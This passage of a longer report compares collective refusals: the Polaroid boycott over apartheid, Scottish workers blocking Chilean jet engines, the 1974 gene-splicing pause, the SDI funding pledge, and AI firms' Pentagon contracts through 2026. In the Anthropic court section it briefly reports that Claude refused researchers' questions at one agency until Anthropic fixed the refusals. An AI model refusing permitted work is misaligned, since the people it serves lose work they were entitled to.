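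Hunter and Williams founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, which demanded that Polaroid stop all sales in South Africa, state its position on apartheid publicly in both the United States and South Africa, and give its South African profits to African liberation movements.

Polaroid's founder, Edwin Land, wanted people to see the company as progressive, and after the murder of Martin Luther King in 1968 it set out to hire more Black workers. They made up 10% of its staff by 1971, according to Moya Magazine's *The Labour of Solidarity*. In October 1970 more than 200 people, most of them workers, came to a lunchtime rally outside the company's offices. Unger (1970), in *Workers Protest Polaroid's Policy*, reported that a spokesman would not respond to the demands until somebody presented them officially. The campaigners said the company refused to meet them, and on October 27 they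 called for a worldwide boycott of its products. Collective Action in Tech, a database of protests by technology workers, calls it probably the first anti-apartheid boycott of an American corporation.

Polaroid responded by sending a delegation to South Africa, according to African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*. In January 1971 it announced what it called an experiment. It would stop selling to the South African government, but its distributor there, Frank and Hirsch, could keep selling to everyone else. Polaroid would also press the distributor to pay and train its Black employees better, and would give money for Black students' education. After a year it decided to continue. Polaroid had agreed to end the sales that Hunter and Williams objected to first, but it stayed in the country and relied on Frank and Hirsch, an independent company, to police its own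 compliance with the ban.

The campaigners rejected the experiment and continued the boycott. Polaroid fired Hunter for organising it, and Williams left the company too. *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid* describes a later rally where Hunter issued a "People's Warrant" against Land for mass murder and set fire to four Polaroid cameras. Losing her and Williams did not hinder Polaroid's business in South Africa, because other people could do their jobs and neither of them handled the goods that went there.

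The boycott's financial effect is uncertain. In an October 1971 press release, which Science for the People reprinted as *Press Release from Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* (1972), the campaigners claimed that the boycott had cost Polaroid $15 million in sales. They seem to have based this figure on losses that Polaroid had reported, but other factors, such as the recently ended US recession, could have contributed to those losses. Even if the boycott caused the whole loss, it was roughly 3% of Polaroid's annual sales.

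In November 1977 the *Boston Globe* reported that Frank and Hirsch had been secretly selling Polaroid products to the South African government despite the ban. The evidence came from a former employee of the distributor who had copied a delivery record. Polaroid ended its contract with Frank and Hirsch and left South Africa.

Hunter and Williams's campaign made the secret sales a scandal, although they did not uncover the sales themselves. The *Globe* could report that Polaroid had broken its 1971 promise, which the company probably would not have made without the boycott. Other pressures had grown by 1977. The South African police had killed hundreds of people after the Soweto uprising the year before, and American churches and students were urging companies to pull out. South Africa was also a small market for Polaroid, so leaving cost the company little money.

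Polaroid's withdrawal had little effect on the pass system, and the pass laws lasted until 1986. According to the company, its equipment had produced 20% of the passbook photographs taken in 1970, so the government already relied on other cameras for the rest. The campaign may have mattered more as an example, since activists went on to target other companies, including General Motors and Barclays Bank, though nobody can say how many of them would have done so anyway.

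### The engines at East Kilbride

On September 11, 1973, the Chilean armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and Hawker Hunter jets fired rockets into his palace. Rolls-Royce overhauled the jets' Avon engines at East Kilbride, near Glasgow, where about 3,000 people worked. Three days after the coup, the factory's shop stewards, who were elected union representatives, passed a resolution condemning it. The historian Ann Jones writes in *No Truck with the Chilean Junta!* that a Communist proposed the resolution and an openly right-wing colleague seconded it, which helped to unite the workforce.

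In March 1974 Bob Fulton, an engine inspector, saw from his next job card that the engine belonged to the Chilean air force. Fulton was a churchgoer who had fought in Italy in the Second World War. He told his colleague Stuart Barr, who wrote "black" on the main components, a trade unionist's instruction not to work on them, and the fitters complied. The factory had plenty of other military customers, and when The Herald asked the men in 2018 what was different about this one, Fulton answered, "They were shooting and killing trade unionists."

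The factory's elected works committee adopted the refusal and extended it to all the Chilean engines. There were eight, although the workers knew of only four. Managers warned that Chile might sue and that bad publicity could cost jobs, but they stayed polite, and nobody lost pay.

Rolls-Royce could not easily have found other people to do the work. Everyone on the shop floor belonged to a union, and new workers had to join one. Overhauling an Avon engine also meant taking it apart completely, which required a lot of skilled labour. In terms of the replacement formula, higher pay would have attracted almost nobody.

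Chile could have sent its next engines elsewhere, and one newspaper report suggested that a Rolls-Royce subsidiary in Brazil might take over the contract. But the eight engines already in Scotland were hard to move. Four of them together weighed six tonnes, and moving them required special equipment, lorries and drivers. Many of the drivers belonged to another sympathetic union.

The engineers' national union, the AUEW, was a less reliable ally, and after about four months the refusal depended mainly on the people in the factory. In May 1974 the union's executive endorsed the refusal and told all of its roughly 2,700 branches to stop work on weapons for Chile. In September, after the government and Rolls-Royce lobbied it, the executive ordered the East Kilbride members to finish the engines. The stewards risked losing their union credentials if they disobeyed, but Fulton and others still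 refused. Their colleagues put the engines together with the bolts loose, packed them in crates without protection against corrosion, and left them in the yard.

In 1975 somebody secretly moved four of the engines to a warehouse in nearby Paisley. The transport workers' union threatened to disrupt the haulier's other business if he moved them again, but the engines eventually reached Chile. The other four stayed in the yard. In 1977 managers asked for somebody to treat the corrosion on them, and the workers refused.

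By June 1978 a Scottish court had ordered the engines returned to Chile, according to Hansard (1978), the record of debates in Parliament. The government granted an export licence in July. Lawyers warned the stewards that they could be jailed for contempt of court if they picketed. A meeting of 1,500 workers decided neither to obstruct the removal nor to help with it. At four in the morning on August 26, while the factory was closed for its annual holiday, a sheriff arrived with two lorries bearing false number plates and the name of a nonexistent haulage firm. Loading the engines took two hours. They had been at the factory for nearly four and a half years since Fulton's refusal.

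### What the refusal did to the Chilean air force

The largest claims about the boycott's effect come from Felipe Bustos Sierra, a Chilean exile's son who made the documentary *Nae Pasaran* (2018) about it. In Left Foot Forward's *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (2015), he based that claim on the workers' memories and recently declassified documents. The synopsis in the British Council's *Nae Pasaran* repeats that the workers grounded half of the air force. In the film, a Chilean air force general, speaking some forty years later, goes further and says that for a time the regime had no planes that could fly.

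Documents from the 1970s support the claim of a serious engine shortage, but they don't confirm that half the air force was grounded. On May 30, 1974, the American embassy in Santiago cabled Washington about Chile's interest in buying American jets (US State Department, *Sale of A-4 Aircraft in Latin America*, 1974). The embassy described the Hunters as the air force's combat element and expected their spare engines to run out by the end of June. It warned that the whole fleet might be grounded by the end of the year unless Chile found more engines, and it blamed Britain's refusal to make further sales.

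An article in the collection *Chile* gave a similar warning about the country's 18 Hunters, and blamed the British government for stopping overhauls and spare parts. Chile got some relief in 1974, when its pilots flew six newly bought Hunters over from England, according to *46 Años de la Operación Atlante* (2020), a Chilean air force bulletin.

The missing engines alone almost certainly did not ground "half the air force for four years". A Hunter has one engine, so eight missing engines could ground at most eight aircraft, or 44% of the fleet of 18 Hunters. The air force also had transport planes, trainers and helicopters, and it acquired American F-5 fighters in 1976. Once the four engines from Paisley had reached Chile, the four still in Scotland could have grounded less than a quarter of the Hunters.

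A wider shortage of parts, for which the British government was partly responsible, could have grounded more aircraft. On May 21, 1974, two months after Fulton's refusal, Prime Minister Harold Wilson told Parliament that Britain's obligations to supply spares would have to end along with the overhauls (Hansard, 1974). History of War's *Hawker Hunter Mark 71* also links the fleet's decline to the British embargo.

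The workers may have brought about that policy. In April, ministers had said they would honour Chile's existing arms contracts. They did so for the warships under construction in British yards, where most of the engineers kept working, but not for the engines. Campaigners for Chile credited the Rolls-Royce workers, and the timing supports this. But the engine contract was worth only £70,000 a year, compared with £50 million for the warships and some smaller projects, so ministers had an obvious reason to give up the engines first.

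The evidence is clearer for the eight engines themselves. Wilson's government wanted to end future overhauls, but it asked the union to finish the engines already at East Kilbride so that the government could get rid of them. If the workers had agreed, Chile would probably have had all eight back in 1974. The government withdrew the engines' export licences only in 1975, after further atrocities in Chile. From then on, both the workers and the government blocked their return.

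Six weeks after the lorries took the last four engines, the Chilean air force announced that they were back in service. John Keenan, one of the stewards, told The Herald that he and his colleagues knew the engines wouldn't be flying. The severe corrosion that Jones describes makes Keenan's account more likely.

Nobody has shown that the missing engines saved lives. Pinochet's soldiers and secret police did most of their killing and torturing on the ground and didn't need jets for it. According to Bustos Sierra, though, news of the boycott reached air force officers in their cells, where they were under sentence of death for refusing to join the coup. In 2015 Chile awarded Fulton, Keenan and their colleague Robert Somerville a medal.

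### Bottlenecks and protection

The East Kilbride workers had leverage because the engines could not fly again until somebody in their factory had worked on them. Hunter and Williams had no comparable leverage, since Polaroid could keep supplying South Africa with cameras and film without their help. They could only try to make those shipments embarrassing or expensive, which required help from customers, newspapers and eventually somebody inside Frank and Hirsch. Polaroid could also punish them one at a time, whereas Rolls-Royce would have had to confront the whole factory to punish Fulton.

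Control of a bottleneck is not enough if using it means people lose their jobs. In 1974, some 500 engineers at the Scott Lithgow shipyard, also in the west of Scotland, were building two submarines for Chile. They belonged to the same union as Fulton and had the same instruction to stop, but they voted to carry on. A submarine takes years to build, and their shop steward said that stopping would put hundreds of men out of work. The East Kilbride workers, by contrast, could set the Chilean engines aside and work on the next customer's.

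Jones concludes that British workers boycotted Chile almost exclusively where doing so did not threaten their jobs or conditions. The one exception she found was in 1975 and 1976, when 600 unemployed seamen in Liverpool refused to join the ships of a company that traded with Chile, until they needed the money too badly to hold out.

By this standard, Hunter risked more than Fulton did and achieved less at first. She was also asking for more, since Polaroid had to stop doing business in a whole country to satisfy her, while Rolls-Royce had to give up one small contract. A union would have made Hunter harder to fire, but it might not have persuaded her colleagues to stop shipments if they thought they would lose their own jobs.

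British unions have also lost some of the legal freedom that the East Kilbride workers had. The Herald noted in 2018 that employment law had made such a boycott impossible, so the Google DeepMind staff in London who have sought to unionise could not rely on the same protection.

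## Scientists' collective pledges on gene splicing and missile defence

Most scientists don't belong to a union like the one at East Kilbride, but they can publish a pledge and ask their colleagues to keep it. In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments, and every laboratory seems to have complied. In 1985, physicists began collecting signatures from colleagues who would refuse money for research on a planned missile shield. Nearly 7,000 people eventually signed, but the programme still had many more applicants than it could fund.

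### The Berg letter

Gene splicing, or recombinant-DNA research, joins DNA from different organisms. By 1973, biologists could splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and produce as many copies of the gene as they wanted. They usually used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

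Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria but gave up the experiment. Two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other laboratories were asking for plasmids so that they could do similar work. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. His own restraint had not stopped others from pursuing the work, so he tried to get everyone to hold back together.

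Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

The scientists feared that bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA could spread among people and make cancer more common. For other experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully.

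Berg and colleagues conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. They proposed an international meeting early in 1975 to review the evidence. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.

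Several of the scientists who requested the pause were ahead in this research. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed the plasmid technique, and David Hogness and Ronald Davis had unpublished results from splicing fruit-fly DNA. A rival who ignored the request could have overtaken them while they waited.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so somebody may have broken the moratorium in secret. But a biologist would have gained little from doing so, because scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it.

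### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with some lawyers and journalists. The scientists agreed that most gene-splicing work should go ahead, under safeguards that matched its estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, set out four levels of containment.

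| Estimated risk | Main precautions, added to those above | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Splicing DNA between bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory | DNA from mammals, birds and animal viruses |
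| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Giving the most virulent human pathogens resistance to more drugs |

Berg and colleagues trusted most in using bacteria that could not survive in nature. Biologists at the meeting had realised that they could breed such strains, which would make even a careless accident much less dangerous. The participants continued to defer a few experiments that they thought no existing laboratory could contain. These included cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

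The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* says that the recommendations became the model for NIH's guidelines, first issued in June 1976. Biologists who did this research with NIH money had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their funding. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed those clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

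NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, as evidence accumulated that the hazards were smaller than biologists had feared. The pause therefore probably didn't prevent an epidemic. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and the pause delayed only a small share of biologists' experiments, by about seven months.

Critics objected more to who had made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, although they were making public policy. The five organisers of the Asilomar meeting, all biologists, confined it to the safety of experiments and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Their statement has only a sentence or two on problems that might follow when industry, medicine and agriculture took up the technique. Even on safety, Berg and colleagues acknowledged that biologists who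 splice DNA do not usually study how bacteria survive and spread, which was what they most needed to know.

The narrow agenda probably made it easier to reach agreement in a few days. It's less clear that excluding the public helped. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this work, halted the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied them. After several months the panel came to much the same conclusion as the scientists, and recommended allowing the experiments under slightly stricter rules than NIH's.

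### Why Parnas would not trust the missile shield

In March 1983, President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, partly from space. Its computers would have had to detect an attack, pick out tens of thousands of warheads from among even more decoys, aim the weapons and check what they had hit.

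David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on the software of Navy fighter jets, joined an advisory panel on the missile shield's computing in May 1985. The panel paid $1,000 a day. He resigned on June 28 and sent the Pentagon eight short essays explaining why. He did not object to weapons work in general.

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by contrasting software with most other engineering. When continuous functions describe a machine, a small change in conditions causes a small change in behaviour, so engineers can calculate what will happen between the points they have tested. But a small change in a program's input can send it down an entirely different path, and nobody can test every path. A program with just 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion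 years to get through them.

Programmers get round this by trial and error, releasing a program and correcting it as users find the mistakes. Parnas argued that this would not work for the shield:

- An enemy could conceal what its missiles and decoys looked like and change them on the day, so nobody could write a specification that engineers could rely on.
- Nobody could test the whole system realistically before the war it was meant for.
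- The war would last an hour or so, which left no time for repairs. Programmers often fixed military software in the field, sometimes flying out to Navy ships by helicopter.
- The enemy would be attacking the system's own sensors, computers and communications. Software can cope with failures if they are rare, predictable and unconnected, but an attacker would cause many at once.

He also rejected the proposed remedies. Better programming methods reduce errors without eliminating them, and they work best for engineers who have built something similar before. He least trusted AI programs that used rules of thumb collected from human experts, and he doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Mathematicians had managed to prove the correctness only of programs well under 500 lines long. Even a proof would show only that the shield's program met its specification,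 which might itself be wrong.

In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), Parnas argued that a country that couldn't trust its shield would still have to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, so nuclear weapons would not be obsolete. He therefore did not need to show that the shield would fail.

Some of Parnas's colleagues agreed with him about the software but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for good research. Parnas asked whether it was honest to accept public money for a hope they did not share, but he left the question unanswered, saying he was no expert on moral questions. He argued instead that the money would be badly spent, because few of the officials who chose the projects had done successful research or built large systems, and that an ordinary research programme could fund any good work. He added that every member of the panel stood to profit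 if SDI continued. Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, reported an excuse that doesn't depend on competition. Scientists who knew Reagan's shield wasn't real had repeatedly told him that it was good for their laboratories.

In his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985), McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", accused critics of the software of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. He wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He may have been right, but the SDI software still lacked a specification to verify it against.

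Two members of the panel who had not resigned, Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, defended the project in a debate with Parnas at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seitz said the software would be feasible if it were designed as a hierarchy of modules, which engineers could build and test more easily than a single large program. Cohen pointed to the space shuttle's complex software. Parnas replied that NASA could delay a launch at the last second, but a president couldn't ask the Soviet Union to delay a war. Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, concludes that Seitz had explained how to build the system but not how anybody could test it, and that Parnas's argument remained unrefuted.

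The two men also judged the shield by different standards. Parnas held it to Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, while Seitz quoted a more modest line from the same speech, about a research programme that would begin to eliminate the threat from missiles. An unreliable shield might still make an attacker hesitate, and some of Reagan's supporters later claimed that the Soviet Union had weakened itself by trying to respond to SDI. Parnas's technical argument is a strong one against what Reagan had promised, but it doesn't refute either of these claims.

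Parnas expected to lose his military contracts over this and was surprised to keep them. SDI could continue without him, so his resignation mattered mainly for what it told other people. Newspapers covered it widely, and his letter and essays reached the White House staff. They appear among the papers of Reagan's adviser Jack Matlock in the Ronald Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985). They got further than Szilard's petition had in 1945, though no one has shown that they changed a decision.

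### The pledge to refuse the money

In the spring of 1985, the SDI office began recruiting university scientists. It received about 3,000 inquiries and advertised the response as overwhelming. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois answered with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", whose text the American Physical Society reproduces. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that every application for the money would imply to Congress that scientists endorsed Reagan's "dangerous fantasy", whatever disclaimers the applicants attached.

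The signers hoped to persuade Congress and the public. American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out that they could have refused the money in silence if refusing it had been their only aim. They had good reason to think their colleagues agreed. In a poll of 549 physicists reported in Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), 67% thought it very unlikely that the shield could protect the American population. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which wanted a ban on space weapons, commissioned the poll.

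By October 1985, the pledge had spread to more than 40 campuses, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty members had signed, and at Princeton 42 of 56, but at Harvard only a third had. By May 1986, the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, including 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986).

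James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, replied that most of the signers worked in fields the programme didn't need. He had an interest in saying so, but support for the pledge was indeed uneven. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell, one of the two universities where the pledge began, told Physics Today that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts. In the first months of 1986, the office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research and could fund about 300. Under the replacement formula, the refusals removed almost no labour, because the office could have lost nine out of ten applicants and still spent its whole budget, though perhaps on weaker research.

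Some critics of SDI opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the signers' concern about the programme but warned against pressing colleagues to turn down research money. Philip Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, published in The Scientist, that the money was a form of political pressure, and that scientists should be free to resist it and to urge others to do the same.

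Most professors who signed gave up only the chance of a grant. A few people inside the programme gave up more. One scientist resigned from a major SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme publicly. He wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job*, published in The Scientist, that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career.

The programme eventually shrank, which historians generally attribute to its technical difficulties, resistance in Congress and the end of the Cold War. Congress repeatedly gave Reagan less money than he requested. In 1987, an American Physical Society study panel with access to classified research found that scientists needed at least another decade to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal in 1991 to stopping a limited attack, and the Clinton administration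 replaced the SDI office in 1993. The pledge may have made it easier for members of Congress to vote against funding, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other causes.

Work on missile defence continued, and Bowyer cites an estimate that America had spent $100 billion on it by 2001. Over 15 years, six of 20 attempts to hit a target in flight had succeeded, and none used a target that seriously tried to evade interception. By then, planners were preparing to stop a handful of warheads instead of tens of thousands.

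### Why the biologists' pause held

In 1974, only a few laboratories could splice genes, and others were asking them for plasmids, so the biologists who proposed the pause controlled some of the materials a rival would need. The Strategic Defense Initiative, by contrast, employed people from many fields, largely at contractors and weapons laboratories, and could do without any one university department.

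Collective restraint can fail even when only a few laboratories are involved. In 1939, Leo Szilard and a few other physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing their work on fission so that Germany couldn't use it. A group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed.

The biologists also shared funders and journals. Berg and colleagues had the backing of the National Academy of Sciences and published their appeal in both *Science* and *Nature*. A biologist who broke the pause could claim the discovery only by revealing the violation to those journals' readers, and probably to NIH. Competitors therefore had good reason to expect one another to wait, and players in an assurance game need that confidence to cooperate. The physicists had no such leverage because their funder, the SDI office, rewarded people who ignored the pledge, and any money one physicist refused was left for others.

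Biologists knew the pause would be short, because Berg and colleagues had asked for a meeting early the next year. They could also continue most of their other work during it. The AI companies that announced voluntary delays in 2026 also found it easier to stop for a few weeks than indefinitely. The physicists set no date for reconsidering their pledge and meant to refuse the money for as long as the government offered it.

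Finally, biologists had reason to fear for themselves. A dangerous bacterium that escaped from a flask would probably infect the people in the laboratory first, and lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they might be liable for injuries to their staff. By contrast, a physicist who took SDI's money was no more likely to die in a nuclear war than one who refused it.

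## Military AI contracts from 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Google's staff got their whole company to give up a Pentagon contract, whereas the physicists who signed the pledge against missile defence could turn down money only for themselves. Over the next eight years, another company took over the work, and Google withdrew its promise not to build AI weapons and signed a broader deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused the terms of a similar deal in early 2026, and several of its rivals accepted them.

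### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with machine learning. The military had far more video than its analysts could watch, and Google supplied image-recognition software that picked out objects such as vehicles for them to review. Early in 2018, employees who had learned of the contract wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for warfare.

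About 4,000 employees signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned. Staff also questioned executives at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss how to protest, according to Andrias in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. In June 2018, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse in 2019. The same month, it published AI principles that included promises not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in other fields, such as cybersecurity.

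Google could easily replace the dozen employees who quit. The letter was a bigger threat, because managers couldn't tell how many of its 4,000 signers would leave too. Giving up Maven also cost Google little, since the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although executives hoped it would lead to much larger ones.

Lovely reports that Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, took over the Maven contract. Nobody has shown that the change of supplier delayed the project. Palantir's version now helps military personnel identify potential targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says the US military has reportedly used it for targeting in the war with Iran.

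The refusal succeeded for employees who didn't want to take part in drone warfare, but probably achieved little for those who wanted to protect the people under the drones, unless Google would have built something more effective than Palantir did. Andrias, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the refusal also convinced employees across the industry that they had real power over what their companies built if they acted together.

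### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

Google's principles still allowed it to sell general-purpose computing to governments with armies. In 2021, Google and Amazon agreed to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids the companies to shut down their services or deny them to particular government bodies. Google had left Maven by letting its contract expire, but it could not leave Nimbus as easily. Before the bid, a Google lawyer had warned that winning would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract", according to an email quoted in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

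Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. HR NEWS collects the evidence against this claim, which shows some links to the Israeli military but not what the military did with the service. In a draft contract that Time obtained, Google billed Israel's defence ministry more than $1 million for consulting on secure access to its cloud. The draft was unsigned, and Time found no evidence that the military used the technology to choose targets. An Israeli procurement document also listed two state-owned arms makers among the bodies that would normally have to use Google or Amazon for any cloud services they bought.

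On April 16, 2024, employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week and more soon afterwards, about 50 in total according to the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid. Google said everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in disruption inside its buildings, while some of the workers said many of those fired had never entered the offices. The workers complained to the US National Labor Relations Board, but no outcome has become public.

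American law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. The Supreme Court has held that this can cover political causes, but only those that relate to the workers' interests as employees. Workers who protest what a customer does with their employer's product may therefore not be protected.

The sit-ins didn't end Nimbus or change its terms, but the dismissals made it better known, even inside the company. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, says she first learned of Nimbus when Google fired the protesters. Not knowing what else to do, she bought a Palestine hoodie and wore it to the office. She later helped organise her colleagues.

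In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was one of the two executives who announced the change. Lovely writes that when Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they had turned down twice as much money from Facebook because they did not think Mark Zuckerberg shared their ethical concerns. Google had agreed that no military would ever use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any AGI it built, but the board met only once. A Time journalist asked Hassabis whether dropping the weapons promise was a compromise he had made to keep pursuing AGI. He said it was not, and that people could no longer take for granted that democratic values would win.

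In 2018, Google employees won a policy that executives could cancel without asking them. It lasted more than six years and may have kept some of Google's best engineering out of weapons, but nobody has measured whether it did.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic does not object to military work in general. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By then the Pentagon had been using Anthropic's model Claude for some months, under a usage policy written for governments. In September 2025 the Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful uses", according to an Anthropic court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using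 Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a leaked memo that a Pentagon promise to use AI lawfully was not enough. The Pentagon can legally buy data about Americans from commercial vendors, including records of where they go. It could then use AI to build profiles of the whole population, including people's loyalties. Near the end of the negotiations, Amodei wrote, officials offered to accept Anthropic's terms if it deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", the one line that covered this case exactly. The memo gives only one side's account of a private negotiation.

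Early in March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic therefore lost much more than the business it had turned down. Lovely says the government had previously applied this label only to companies tied to hostile foreign governments.

This also made it harder for other companies to refuse. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to refuse the Pentagon's terms, with the same payoffs as in the assurance game described earlier. Each gets 3 if both refuse and 1 if both accept. If only one refuses, it gets 0 and the other gets 2.5. A company should refuse if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose a government penalty then lowers the value of refusing alone to −1. If *p* is the chance that the rival refuses, refusing is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) on average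 and accepting is still worth 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*), so a company should refuse only if *p* is above 80%.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
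| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful, with a permanent injunction | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

The California judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive, holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

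The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said an operation under consideration would violate its terms of use. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority still thought it reasonable to see a risk, since Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law required malicious intent.

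The majority read the law to mean that a supplier can be a security risk without intending harm. Anthropic argues that this turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. It asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the government. The Pentagon had set a deadline of September 30 for ending all work that involved Anthropic.

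### The companies that accepted the terms

Nearly 1,000 employees at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI, both rivals of Anthropic, took its side by signing a letter that opposed the same two uses of their own companies' models. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees went further and asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google had no other way to guarantee that nobody would use its AI for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

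Google agreed to do classified work the same month. On May 1, the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements to provide AI on its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Lovely writes that Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services accepted "any lawful use". He writes that OpenAI's readiness to replace Anthropic was big news, while Google signed later and received much less attention.

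Google's contract mentions both of Anthropic's limits. IBTimes UK reports that it restricts domestic mass surveillance, and restricts autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". The staff letters and Anthropic's example may have contributed to this wording, but nobody has shown that they did.

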